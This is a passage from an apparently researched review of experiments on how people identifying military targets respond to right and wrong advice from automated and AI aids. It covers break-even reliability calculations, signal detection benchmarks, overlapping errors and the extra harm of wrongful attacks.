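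These were trained soldiers with real weapons, unlike the students in most of this research, and the error that changed was shooting friendly troops. But the finding comes from comparing a perfect device with a poor one, so it isn't evidence that soldiers with the poor device shot more friendly troops than they would have with an ordinary rifle.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, used a simulation of the rifle-mounted device to study whether telling people how reliable it is changes how much they rely on it. They measured reliance through response bias, a person's general readiness to shoot. A change in response bias can show that an aid has influenced people, but not, by itself, whether they chose their targets better or worse.

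In a more recent military experiment with a different design, people identified aircraft before seeing any advice, so the advice could only confirm or change an answer they had already given (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

### Which results allow a comparison with people working alone

| Task | People | Unaided control | Result on wrong advice | Result on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence, 1990 | Four groups | Yes | More harm from recommendations than from status information | Size of any change unclear |
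| Redirecting Tomahawk missiles, early 2000s | Users of two versions of an aid | No | Automation bias with a ranked recommendation | No comparison with unaided people |
| Search and fire, 2002 | 24 | Yes | Not separated from right advice | Better with a location cue; little change with a firing cue; most harm from both at 50% reliability |
| Identifying aircraft, 1985 | 24 | Yes | Not separated from right advice | No clear change with override; better with screening at high load |
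| Tank gunnery, 2008 | 24 | No | About 38–51% of unflagged enemies found | No comparison with unaided people |
| Spotting camouflaged soldiers, 2001 | 91 | Yes | About 27% misuse | Change from unaided level unclear |
| Live rifle fire, early 2000s | 12 | Not in the main comparison | Not separated from right advice | Reliability affected friendly targets shot, with no significant effect on enemies missed |

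## What happens when an AI adviser contradicts a person's own identification of a target?

Researchers often study advice by having a person answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a classic design, the judge-advisor system, which many studies of people working with AI have adopted. The first answer is the unaided baseline. Because the same person judges the same target with and without advice, differences in difficulty between targets can't distort the comparison.

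The design also makes the harm easy to count when there are only two possible answers. Suppose people identify 70 of 100 aircraft correctly on their own, so unaided accuracy (U) is 70 percent. An adviser that is wrong about all 100 contradicts the 70 right answers and confirms the 30 wrong ones. If people give up half of the contradicted answers, they end with 35 right, so wrong-advice accuracy (W) is 35 percent. An adviser that is right about all 100 contradicts only the 30 wrong answers. If people give up half of those, correct-advice accuracy (C) is 85 percent.

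The drawback is that people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Someone who has just called an aircraft hostile may defend that answer, while someone who sees the label first may never form their own view. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians have moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed at first. The design may therefore understate the influence of an aid that people see from the start, like the recommendation beside the battlefield map. It could also overstate that influence, because asking people to answer again right after contradicting them hints that they should reconsider.

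It can't detect omission errors at all, because everyone has to judge every target before the advice arrives.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the advice was no more accurate than chance. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

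The robot contradicted each participant's first answer in half the rounds, regardless of whether that answer was right. It had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The first experiment had 135 university students, who worked with a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second, run online, had 423 American adults, who saw either the humanoid or a machine that didn't look human.

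| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| First answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Final answers correct in all rounds (estimate) | about 63% | about 53% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports that first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and final choices about 50 percent. In the paper, the final figures near 50 percent cover only the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people kept nearly all their first answers, so their accuracy barely changed. Averaging the two halves gives the estimates in the last row of the table, and an overall loss of about 9 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

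When the robot disagreed, participants in the first experiment were somewhat more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. By back-calculation, they gave up about 72 percent of their wrong answers and 53 percent of their right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, 46 percent of their final answers in these cases would have been right, rather than the actual 54 percent.

The second experiment's figures are harder to reconcile. If people had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, their final answers would have been 45 percent accurate when the robot disagreed. They were 41 percent accurate, which suggests that people reversed right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse a right answer. Both could be true only if first answers were more than 75 percent accurate in the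 rounds where the robot disagreed, which is unlikely because they were 65 percent accurate overall. One of the published figures is probably off by a few points, but the overall loss would still be roughly 10 points.

The first experiment's figures imply that W was about 34 percent and C about 91 percent, compared with 72 percent for U. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 38 points, twice the loss in the 2007 battlefield experiment. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Users of the battlefield map could compare distances still on the screen, while participants in the drone task had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had vanished.

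The participants may also have been more reasonable than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time should switch whenever it disagrees, because on those figures the robot would be right in about 61 percent of the disagreements. Their only clue that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed. It did so in 6 rounds out of 12, whereas a robot that was right 80 percent of the time would have disagreed in 4 or 5, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The experiments therefore show that people place a lot of trust in an unfamiliar machine, but not that they would keep following one they had seen fail.

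The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though it gave no information about whether they were right. Presumably this also happened when they were wrong, in which case some wrong advice did harm that accuracy scores don't measure. An officer who is more confident in a mistaken identification is less likely to ask for a second look.

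Participants were more willing to change their identification when they had first identified a target as an enemy than as a civilian. The advice therefore dissuaded people from attacking more easily than it persuaded them to attack, which matters if killing civilians is the worse error. The advice was still far from harmless, since when the robot disagreed, participants' decisions about firing went against their first identification 62 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

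The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 65 percent of their answers when a machine contradicted them in a plain text box, against 68 percent when the talking humanoid did. The result is therefore more relevant to military software than one might assume from the photographs of the robot. The task is less relevant, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it did not model how armed forces identify targets.

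### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task in which they could check the advice against what they had seen. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to its distinguishing features. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and images that hid part or all of a feature.

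After each first answer, respondents usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

People changed their answer 23 percent of the time, including cases where the advice agreed with them. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so if people changed only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 percent of those cases. That is still a substantial share, though lower than the 58 and 67 percent in the drone experiments.

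Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from an algorithm. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after the algorithm's advice, compared with 18 percent for people who got every round right.

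Respondents who changed their answers didn't necessarily make an error. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, while random guessing would average 50 percent. A person who is guessing does no worse, on average, by following advice that is right half the time, and does better if the advice is right more often. The lower rate of switching among people who knew more about AI could reflect good judgement or obstinacy.

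The appendix has a more direct measure, which covers only the cases in which someone switched from a wrong answer to correct advice or from a right answer to wrong advice. Among people who had scored below 60 percent during practice, about half of the switches made by those with the least AI background were to the correct answer, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This is modest evidence that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to follow. The measure leaves out cases in which people kept their first answer, including those in which they should have changed it.

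### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, because the images in those rounds showed enough for a person to check the advice.

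| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The second and third rows give rates for the same behaviour but use different denominators. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those should have come with AI advice, or about 524 rounds in total. The 516 rounds analysed must therefore include nearly all the easier rounds with advice, whether it was right or wrong. Cadets could not follow wrong advice in rounds where the advice was right, so including those rounds roughly halves the rate. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures come from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice.

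These higher figures show how much accuracy people lost by following wrong advice. With only two possible answers, anyone who switched to follow wrong advice changed a correct decision to an incorrect one. Wrong advice therefore lowered the cadets' accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the public's by about 18.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative, because they seem to include cadets who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of those, nearly nine-tenths, as rejections. Cadets who had been right 77 percent of the time in practice would already have agreed with most of the correct advice, so they probably did not reject that much of it.

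The paper concludes that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and cites this as evidence that algorithm aversion was the more common failing. If the count includes people who already agreed with the advice, the numbers can't support that conclusion. They also can't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse, because the cadets probably had fewer wrong answers for the advice to correct.

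The same counts give a rough estimate of the overall effect. If half the advice was correct, the cadets changed to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the public changed to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. Such advice would have lowered the public's accuracy by about 4 points and made little difference to the cadets'. The cadets' small gain could easily be zero, because the number of rounds with correct advice is an estimate.

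The paper is also inconsistent about how often people changed their answers for any reason. Its tables give 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for the cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 percent, and it doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public in this comparison responded almost equally to both descriptions. Caring about test results is a good habit for an officer, but it didn't help the cadets here because the adviser was wrong just as often under either description.

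### Did military training make the difference?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. The researchers suggest that this education, along with military training in general, made the cadets better judges of the advice, but they say they can't prove it. Their case is fairly weak, mainly because the cadets were much better at the task.

During practice, with feedback and no time limit, the cadets scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent. Most cadets could evidently tell the aircraft apart, while many members of the public were close to guessing. Someone who has recognised the shape of a tail has a reason to keep their answer when an AI contradicts it, but someone who has guessed does not.

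The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. This is evidence against skill as the explanation, but it is not decisive, because the practice scores measure skill crudely. Practice had only five rounds with two possible answers each, so someone who guessed every time would get four or five right almost one time in five. Adjusting for these scores therefore leaves part of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

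The model also adjusts for how much people knew about AI, which had no detectable link to following wrong advice. If lessons about AI had produced the cadets' advantage, people who knew more about AI should probably have made fewer of these errors. Some other part of the cadets' training, such as practice making decisions under pressure, could still be responsible, but the survey didn't measure it.

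The groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar. The researchers rightly reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but people's reactions to advice labelled as AI may well have changed. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public, and all attended one selective American institution, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

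A fairer test would compare cadets before and after their instruction in AI, or compare them with other American students who had practised until they could identify the aircraft equally well. Even if the training worked, most soldiers haven't had it. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that it was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

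### When military personnel see the advice before deciding

An Australian experiment showed people the AI's output while they were still deciding, which avoided the problem of commitment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. The trainees played gunners protecting a patrol. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone, and the trainee could shoot or hold fire. Some clips included labels that imitated object-recognition software and named what was on the screen, correctly or incorrectly, while others had no labels.

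Trainees made about the same share of correct decisions with right labels, wrong labels and no labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. If people resisted wrong advice mainly because they had committed to a first answer, the wrong labels should have noticeably reduced accuracy here.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and that a warning that the labels might be wrong may have led some to ignore them. But the trainees' own identifications weren't especially reliable. In one series of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and the wrong decision in the camera clips was to shoot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels could have prevented such mistakes, but they produced no detectable improvement.

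The labels also differed from the advice in the other experiments because they named objects and didn't recommend whether to shoot. The earlier air-defence and battlefield experiments likewise found that wrong information usually did less harm than a wrong recommendation. But this experiment had only about 970 decisions, split across two series of clips and two levels of video quality, so it could have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

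The largest recent study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), for which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed proposed strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts.

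In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

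These participants were much closer to the people who approve real attacks than students or online volunteers are, and their caution is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. But the study compared two sources of intelligence, so it doesn't give an unaided baseline. Approving fewer AI-supported strikes also doesn't prove algorithm aversion without knowing which strikes were justified. Suppose half of the strikes supported by each source were justified, and participants approved 80 percent of all strikes supported by human intelligence and 70 percent of all strikes supported by the AI. They would appear averse to the algorithm while still approving too many AI-supported strikes.

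## When does wrong advice pull overall accuracy below the unaided level?

Wrong advice made people less accurate in most of the experiments that measured its effect separately. Whether it also lowers their average accuracy depends on how often the aid is right and how much its correct advice helps.

### The break-even formula

Average accuracy with an aid combines correct-advice accuracy (C) and wrong-advice accuracy (W), weighted by the aid's reliability (r):

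rC + (1 − r)W

Setting this equal to unaided accuracy (U) and solving for r gives the break-even reliability:

r = (U − W) / (C − W)

The top of the fraction is the accuracy lost when the advice is wrong, and the bottom is that loss plus the accuracy gained when the advice is right. An aid therefore has to be very reliable to break even if its errors do a lot of harm and its correct advice adds little. In the invented example of 100 engagement problems, U was 75 percent, C was 90 percent and W was 40 percent, so the break-even reliability was 35/50, or 70 percent.

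In the 2007 battlefield experiment, accuracy was 89 percent without the aid (U) and 70 percent when the aid was wrong (W). With an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, average accuracy is 0.8C + 0.14, where C is accuracy when the aid is right. This exceeds 0.89 only if C is above about 94 percent. With an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, average accuracy would be only 88 percent even if C were 100 percent. At that value of C, an aid would have to be right about 63 percent of the time to match unaided accuracy.

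These figures illustrate the formula and are not a re-analysis of the experiment, because W changes with reliability. Wrong recommendations did more harm at 80 percent reliability than at 60 percent, so W was probably above 70 percent with the less reliable aid. If it was 75 percent, that aid could have raised overall accuracy slightly above the unaided level, but only if C was above 98 percent.

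Two experiments provide all three accuracy figures, though the drone task figures are back-calculated from published results. The battlefield figures come from the 2012 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues.

| Experiment | U | C | W | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield engagement, 2012, high enzyme activity | 82.5% | 90.6% | 75.4% | 47% |
| Battlefield engagement, 2012, low enzyme activity | 83.9% | 90.8% | 86.5% | None |
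| Simulated drone strikes, 2024, first experiment | 72% | 91% | 34% | 67% |

The low-activity group has no break-even point because its members did better with wrong advice than with no advice. For the others, the break-even points hold only if C and W would stay the same at a different reliability. This is doubtful, particularly for the drone task, where the advice was no better than chance.

### The 70 percent crossover

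Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for a general break-even point in the published research. According to their abstract, they collected 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 20 studies, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) put the number of studies at 16 in *Separation Management*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from experiments that tested several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

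Scores based on statistical significance give a trivial difference in a large study more weight than a big difference in a small one. Rein and colleagues used the size of each difference instead. They kept nine of the 16 studies, dropped the others mostly because they lacked a suitable unaided comparison, and added three. Their 34 comparisons gave a crossover of 65 percent, but with a confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results.

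Every comparison in which the aid did harm came from two studies, which the same research group ran with similar flying tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have found a crossover, because people in the other ten studies did at least as well with the aid as without it. Some of the comparisons also measured speed, so the crossover isn't strictly a break-even point for accuracy.

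The FAA review includes one military task, from a 2009 study by Wang and colleagues that simulated a rifle-mounted identification device. People did better with the device than without it whether it was right 75 or 88 percent of the time, but only the improvement at 88 percent was statistically significant.

A more recent meta-analysis also found a threshold near 70 percent, but for a different measure. Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people used an alerting aid while doing a second task. As the aid became more accurate, people checked its output less and followed it blindly more often. Blind following overtook checking when about 70 percent of the aid's alarms, or about 60 percent of its silences, were correct.

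Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's result, but the similarity may well be a coincidence. The dissertation's thresholds describe when people stop checking, not when they become more accurate than they would be alone. The data on checking came from only three studies of alarms and two of silences.

### Why no single threshold holds for every task

The formula gives no universal threshold, because U, C and W all depend on the task and the people doing it. The more accurate people are without help, the less an aid can improve their accuracy and the more it can reduce it. In the 2019 experiment reported in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid clearly helped novices detect prohibited items but made no significant difference to certified screeners, who performed much better than novices when unaided. Task difficulty matters for the same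 reason. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), the benefits of an aid were evident when people categorised shapes that were hard to tell apart.

The number of possible answers matters too, which is probably why location cues that were right only half the time still helped people in the search experiment.

Two aids with the same reliability can have different effects. In one of the flying studies that Rein and colleagues reviewed, both aids were right 60 percent of the time. One caught every event but gave many false alarms, and people did more than two standard deviations worse with it than without it. The other gave no false alarms but missed 80 percent of events, and people's performance with it ranged from one standard deviation worse to slightly better. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion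 about which errors to avoid. In that paper, aids prone to misses appeared harmful, and an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy.

An aid's reliability also depends on which cases its designers count. The FAA reviewers assessed software that warns air traffic controllers about potential conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the whole interval if they counted none of those pairs. Targeting software would pose the same problem, because an aid that correctly ignores thousands of empty fields can have a very high reliability and still be wrong about most of the buildings it flags.

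### When the aid is less accurate than its user

The battlefield aid was less accurate than the people using it. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues provides some evidence that such aids help on average, even though they seem likely to do harm. In the 121 results where people alone outperformed the AI alone, people did better with the AI than without it, by 0.39 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations where the AI was more accurate. Simulated AI, which is closer to what many of the military experiments used, also produced a gain.

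The 2026 update is less encouraging, since Vaccaro and colleagues found large gains only where the AI was stronger. The two results may still be consistent, because the update covers only generative AI and only a minority of its experiments tested the AI alone.

Both analyses may overstate the average gain. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when researchers are more likely to publish favourable results. The evidence makes it hard to argue that an aid less accurate than its user generally does harm, but it does not settle whether such an aid helps much.

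### How well could people use the advice?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two kinds of things apart, gives a benchmark for how much an aid could help. Suppose an observer must decide whether an aircraft is hostile. Hostile aircraft give more evidence of hostility on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The observer calls an aircraft hostile if the evidence exceeds some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). If both kinds of aircraft are equally common and the threshold lies midway between the averages, a d′ of 2 gives 84 percent accuracy and a d′ of 3 gives 93 percent.

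An aid has a d′ as well. If the person and the aid make independent errors and the aid reports how strong its evidence is, an ideal user would weight the two sources by their sensitivity and achieve:

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal. Participants decided whether each image contained more orange or blue dots. An aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave its answer first. Participants knew how reliable it was and learned after each image whether they had been right.

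In the first of three experiments, participants had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and were 84 percent accurate without the aid. Ideal use of the aid would have raised their d′ to about 3.6 and their accuracy to 96 percent. Their accuracy rose to 90 percent, only half of the possible gain. They would have scored 93 percent by accepting every answer the aid gave.

Participants' sensitivity was closest to that of someone who accepts the aid's answer 93 percent of the time, matching its reliability, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. They probably weren't following that rule, though, because it would have made them favour the aid's answers much more than they did. Participants in the first experiment, who also saw a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was, did no better than those in the second, who saw only its answer. A points system in the third experiment made little difference.

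McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, attributes such results to people disregarding good advice, and adds that pairs of people combine their judgements considerably more efficiently than a person and an aid do. Similarly, participants in a face-matching task in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) were less accurate on average than the algorithm they used, which was right 95 percent of the time.

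Poor aids leave much less room for improvement. By the formula above, an aid that is right 60 percent of the time could raise an ideal user's accuracy only from 84 to 85 percent. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell the stimuli apart, but the 60 percent aid did not. Schuler reports that people nevertheless came closer to the ideal with less reliable aids, presumably because ignoring a nearly useless aid lowers accuracy very little.

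An ideal user never does worse on average with an aid than without one, because they ignore advice that doesn't help. But even an ideal user does worse in the cases where the advice is wrong. For example, a person who is right 89 percent of the time on a two-way choice without help might use an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, makes independent errors and gives only its answer. The person's best strategy is to require less evidence to agree with the aid than to contradict it. They would then be right about 96 percent of the time when the advice is correct and 75 percent when it is wrong, or 92 percent overall.

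The 14-point loss on wrong advice comes with the gain on correct advice, so a loss of that kind doesn't prove that people trusted the aid too much. These figures don't apply directly to the battlefield task, which had 18 possible answers, but its W of 70 percent suggests less overreliance when compared with the ideal 75 percent than with the unaided 89 percent. A low W without a high C to compensate for it would indicate poor use of the aid.

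### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The benchmark assumes that the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's. Simulated aids often meet this condition, but real ones may fail on the same cases as people. Suppose that a person is right about 75 of 100 aircraft and an aid is right about 80, with these invented patterns of error:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
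| Both right | 60 | 70 |
| Only the aid right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |

If the person gives up half of the answers that the aid contradicts, the average net gain is 2.5 answers in both columns. The person corrects 10 answers and spoils 7.5 when errors are independent, and corrects 5 and spoils 2.5 when they overlap. Overlap therefore reduces both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, and experiments with randomly placed errors may exaggerate both.

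Overlap does limit what a more discerning person could achieve. Someone who always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the aid would get 95 answers right with independent errors but only 85 with overlapping ones. Overlap also makes agreement less informative. When the person and the aid agree, they are right 92 percent of the time in the first column and 82 percent in the second. A commander who treats agreement as confirmation would approve three times as many shared mistakes when errors overlap.

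An aid can in some cases lower average accuracy when its evidence overlaps with the user's. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse people who overlook this overlap and treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. They describe the aid's effect as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. If the overlap is moderate, a weak aid can lower accuracy even though it adds some new information, while a sufficiently good one raises it. If the overlap is large, the person using the aid never does better than the person or the aid alone, whichever is more accurate.

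Wrong advice can overturn a sound decision when an officer counts the same evidence twice. Suppose an officer thinks that an aircraft's shape makes it twice as likely to be hostile as friendly, but that its radio signal makes it three times as likely to be friendly. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 3 to 2 that it is friendly. An aid that has analysed only the shape then labels the aircraft hostile. If the officer treats this label as new evidence with the same 2-to-1 weight, although it reflects only the shape they had already considered, the odds become 4 to 3 that the aircraft is hostile.

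Recent measurements suggest that people and AI models share many errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people were right on 62.5 percent of items and an AI model on 65.3 percent. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7 percent of items, compared with about 22 percent if their errors had been independent. The errors of two AI models overlapped even more, so a second model would probably have been a weaker check than a person. Help from the AI changed people's accuracy by only a few percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

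Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items. When people gained from the AI's suggestions, they did so mainly by adopting correct ones, not by catching errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that, in forecasting, people and current models make too many of the same errors for the combination to reliably beat both. None of these tasks involved targeting, where the overlap would depend on whether the operator has any evidence that the aid lacks.

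### When a wrongful attack costs more than a missed target

The break-even formula treats all errors as equally bad, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. If one wrongful attack is as bad as k missed targets (k was 10 in the earlier example), the expected harm is k times the number of wrongful attacks plus the number of missed targets.

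An aid's errors may all push people towards the more serious mistake. The simulated rifle-mounted device sometimes failed to recognise a friend but never mistook an enemy for one. If a soldier assumed that anyone it didn't recognise was an enemy, its errors could lead the soldier to shoot a friend but never to spare an enemy.

Suppose a similar aid labels 100 people, 50 enemies and 50 friends. It labels all the enemies correctly but also labels 10 friends as enemies, so its reliability is 90 percent. The results below are invented.

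| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies missed | 10 | 2 |
| Friends attacked | 5 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 91 |
| Harm if k = 10 | 60 | 72 |

The aid raises accuracy by six percentage points but also raises harm by a fifth. It prevents eight missed targets and causes two additional attacks on friends, so it does more harm than good if attacking a friend is more than four times as harmful as missing a target. The aid already identifies every enemy correctly, so its accuracy on enemies can't be improved.

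Whether an aid lowers overall accuracy also depends on the mix of targets. Experiments often use equal numbers of friends and enemies, but in a city most people an aid assesses may be civilians. If only 10 of the 100 people were enemies and the error rates stayed the same, unaided soldiers would miss 2 enemies and attack 9 of the other 90 people. Soldiers with the aid would miss fewer than one enemy but attack about 13 other people. Average accuracy would fall from 89 to 87 percent, so the aid would do harm even if every error counted equally. Soldiers might become more cautious if they knew how few enemies there were, but a test with equal numbers couldn't show whether they would.

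The evidence needed to justify an attack also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If attacking a friend does 10 times as much harm as failing to attack an enemy (k = 10), attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only when the odds that the target is an enemy are better than 10 to 1. Suppose half of the possible targets are enemies and an aid correctly labels about 80 percent of both enemies and friends. The odds that a target labelled "enemy" is an enemy are then only 4 to 1, so the operator needs independent evidence that favours "enemy" by more than 2.5 to 1. If only one in ten possible targets is an enemy, a target labelled "enemy" is still more likely to be a friend, and the operator's independent evidence would have to favour "enemy" by more than 22.5 to 1.

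## Why do people decide worse with wrong advice than with none?

Even an ideal user of an aid does worse when its advice is wrong, but real users also lose accuracy in ways that don't help them when it is right. An operator who accepts a wrong pairing on the battlefield map may have failed to compare the distances, given the comparison too little weight, or misread or misremembered the distances as agreeing with the recommendation. These errors all lead to the same answer, so researchers can tell them apart only by recording what people looked at or asking them what they saw.

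### Not looking

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people watch their instruments less closely when a computer also monitors those instruments. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a circle on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students also had a computer that announced these events and displayed the right response. These students knew that the computer could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

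The computer gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events. People using it missed 41 percent of these six events, while people without it missed 3 percent of them. Another six times, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and people followed about 65 percent of these instructions.

Over the whole task, people with the computer did better than those without it, averaging 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that also covers this experiment. The computer's users gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. The abstract's statement that people without the computer outperformed those with it is true only of those 12 events.

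By subtraction, people working alone must have got nearly all 12 of those events right, compared with 82 percent of the other 88. The 12 may have been easier, and the scoring was more lenient for the six without alerts, where any response counted as noticing the event. The loss may therefore be a different size for harder events.

The missed events are fairly good evidence that participants weren't looking. When the computer gave no alert, there was no advice to weigh against a gauge in its red zone, so anyone who looked at the gauge would presumably have pressed the button. Participants also underestimated the computer, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. People who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors.

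*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) measured the search for evidence more directly, in a task where people had to identify a hostile ship. They took an average of 15.9 information-gathering steps with an aid and 20.0 without one. Despite searching less, they were more accurate on average with the aid. But even with the aid, people who took more steps tended to be more accurate, and someone who gathers less evidence is less likely to notice that a recommendation is wrong.

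### Looking without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings participants checked as they supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and diagnosed faults such as a blocked valve. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers could see from the log whether someone had opened all the readings needed to test a diagnosis.

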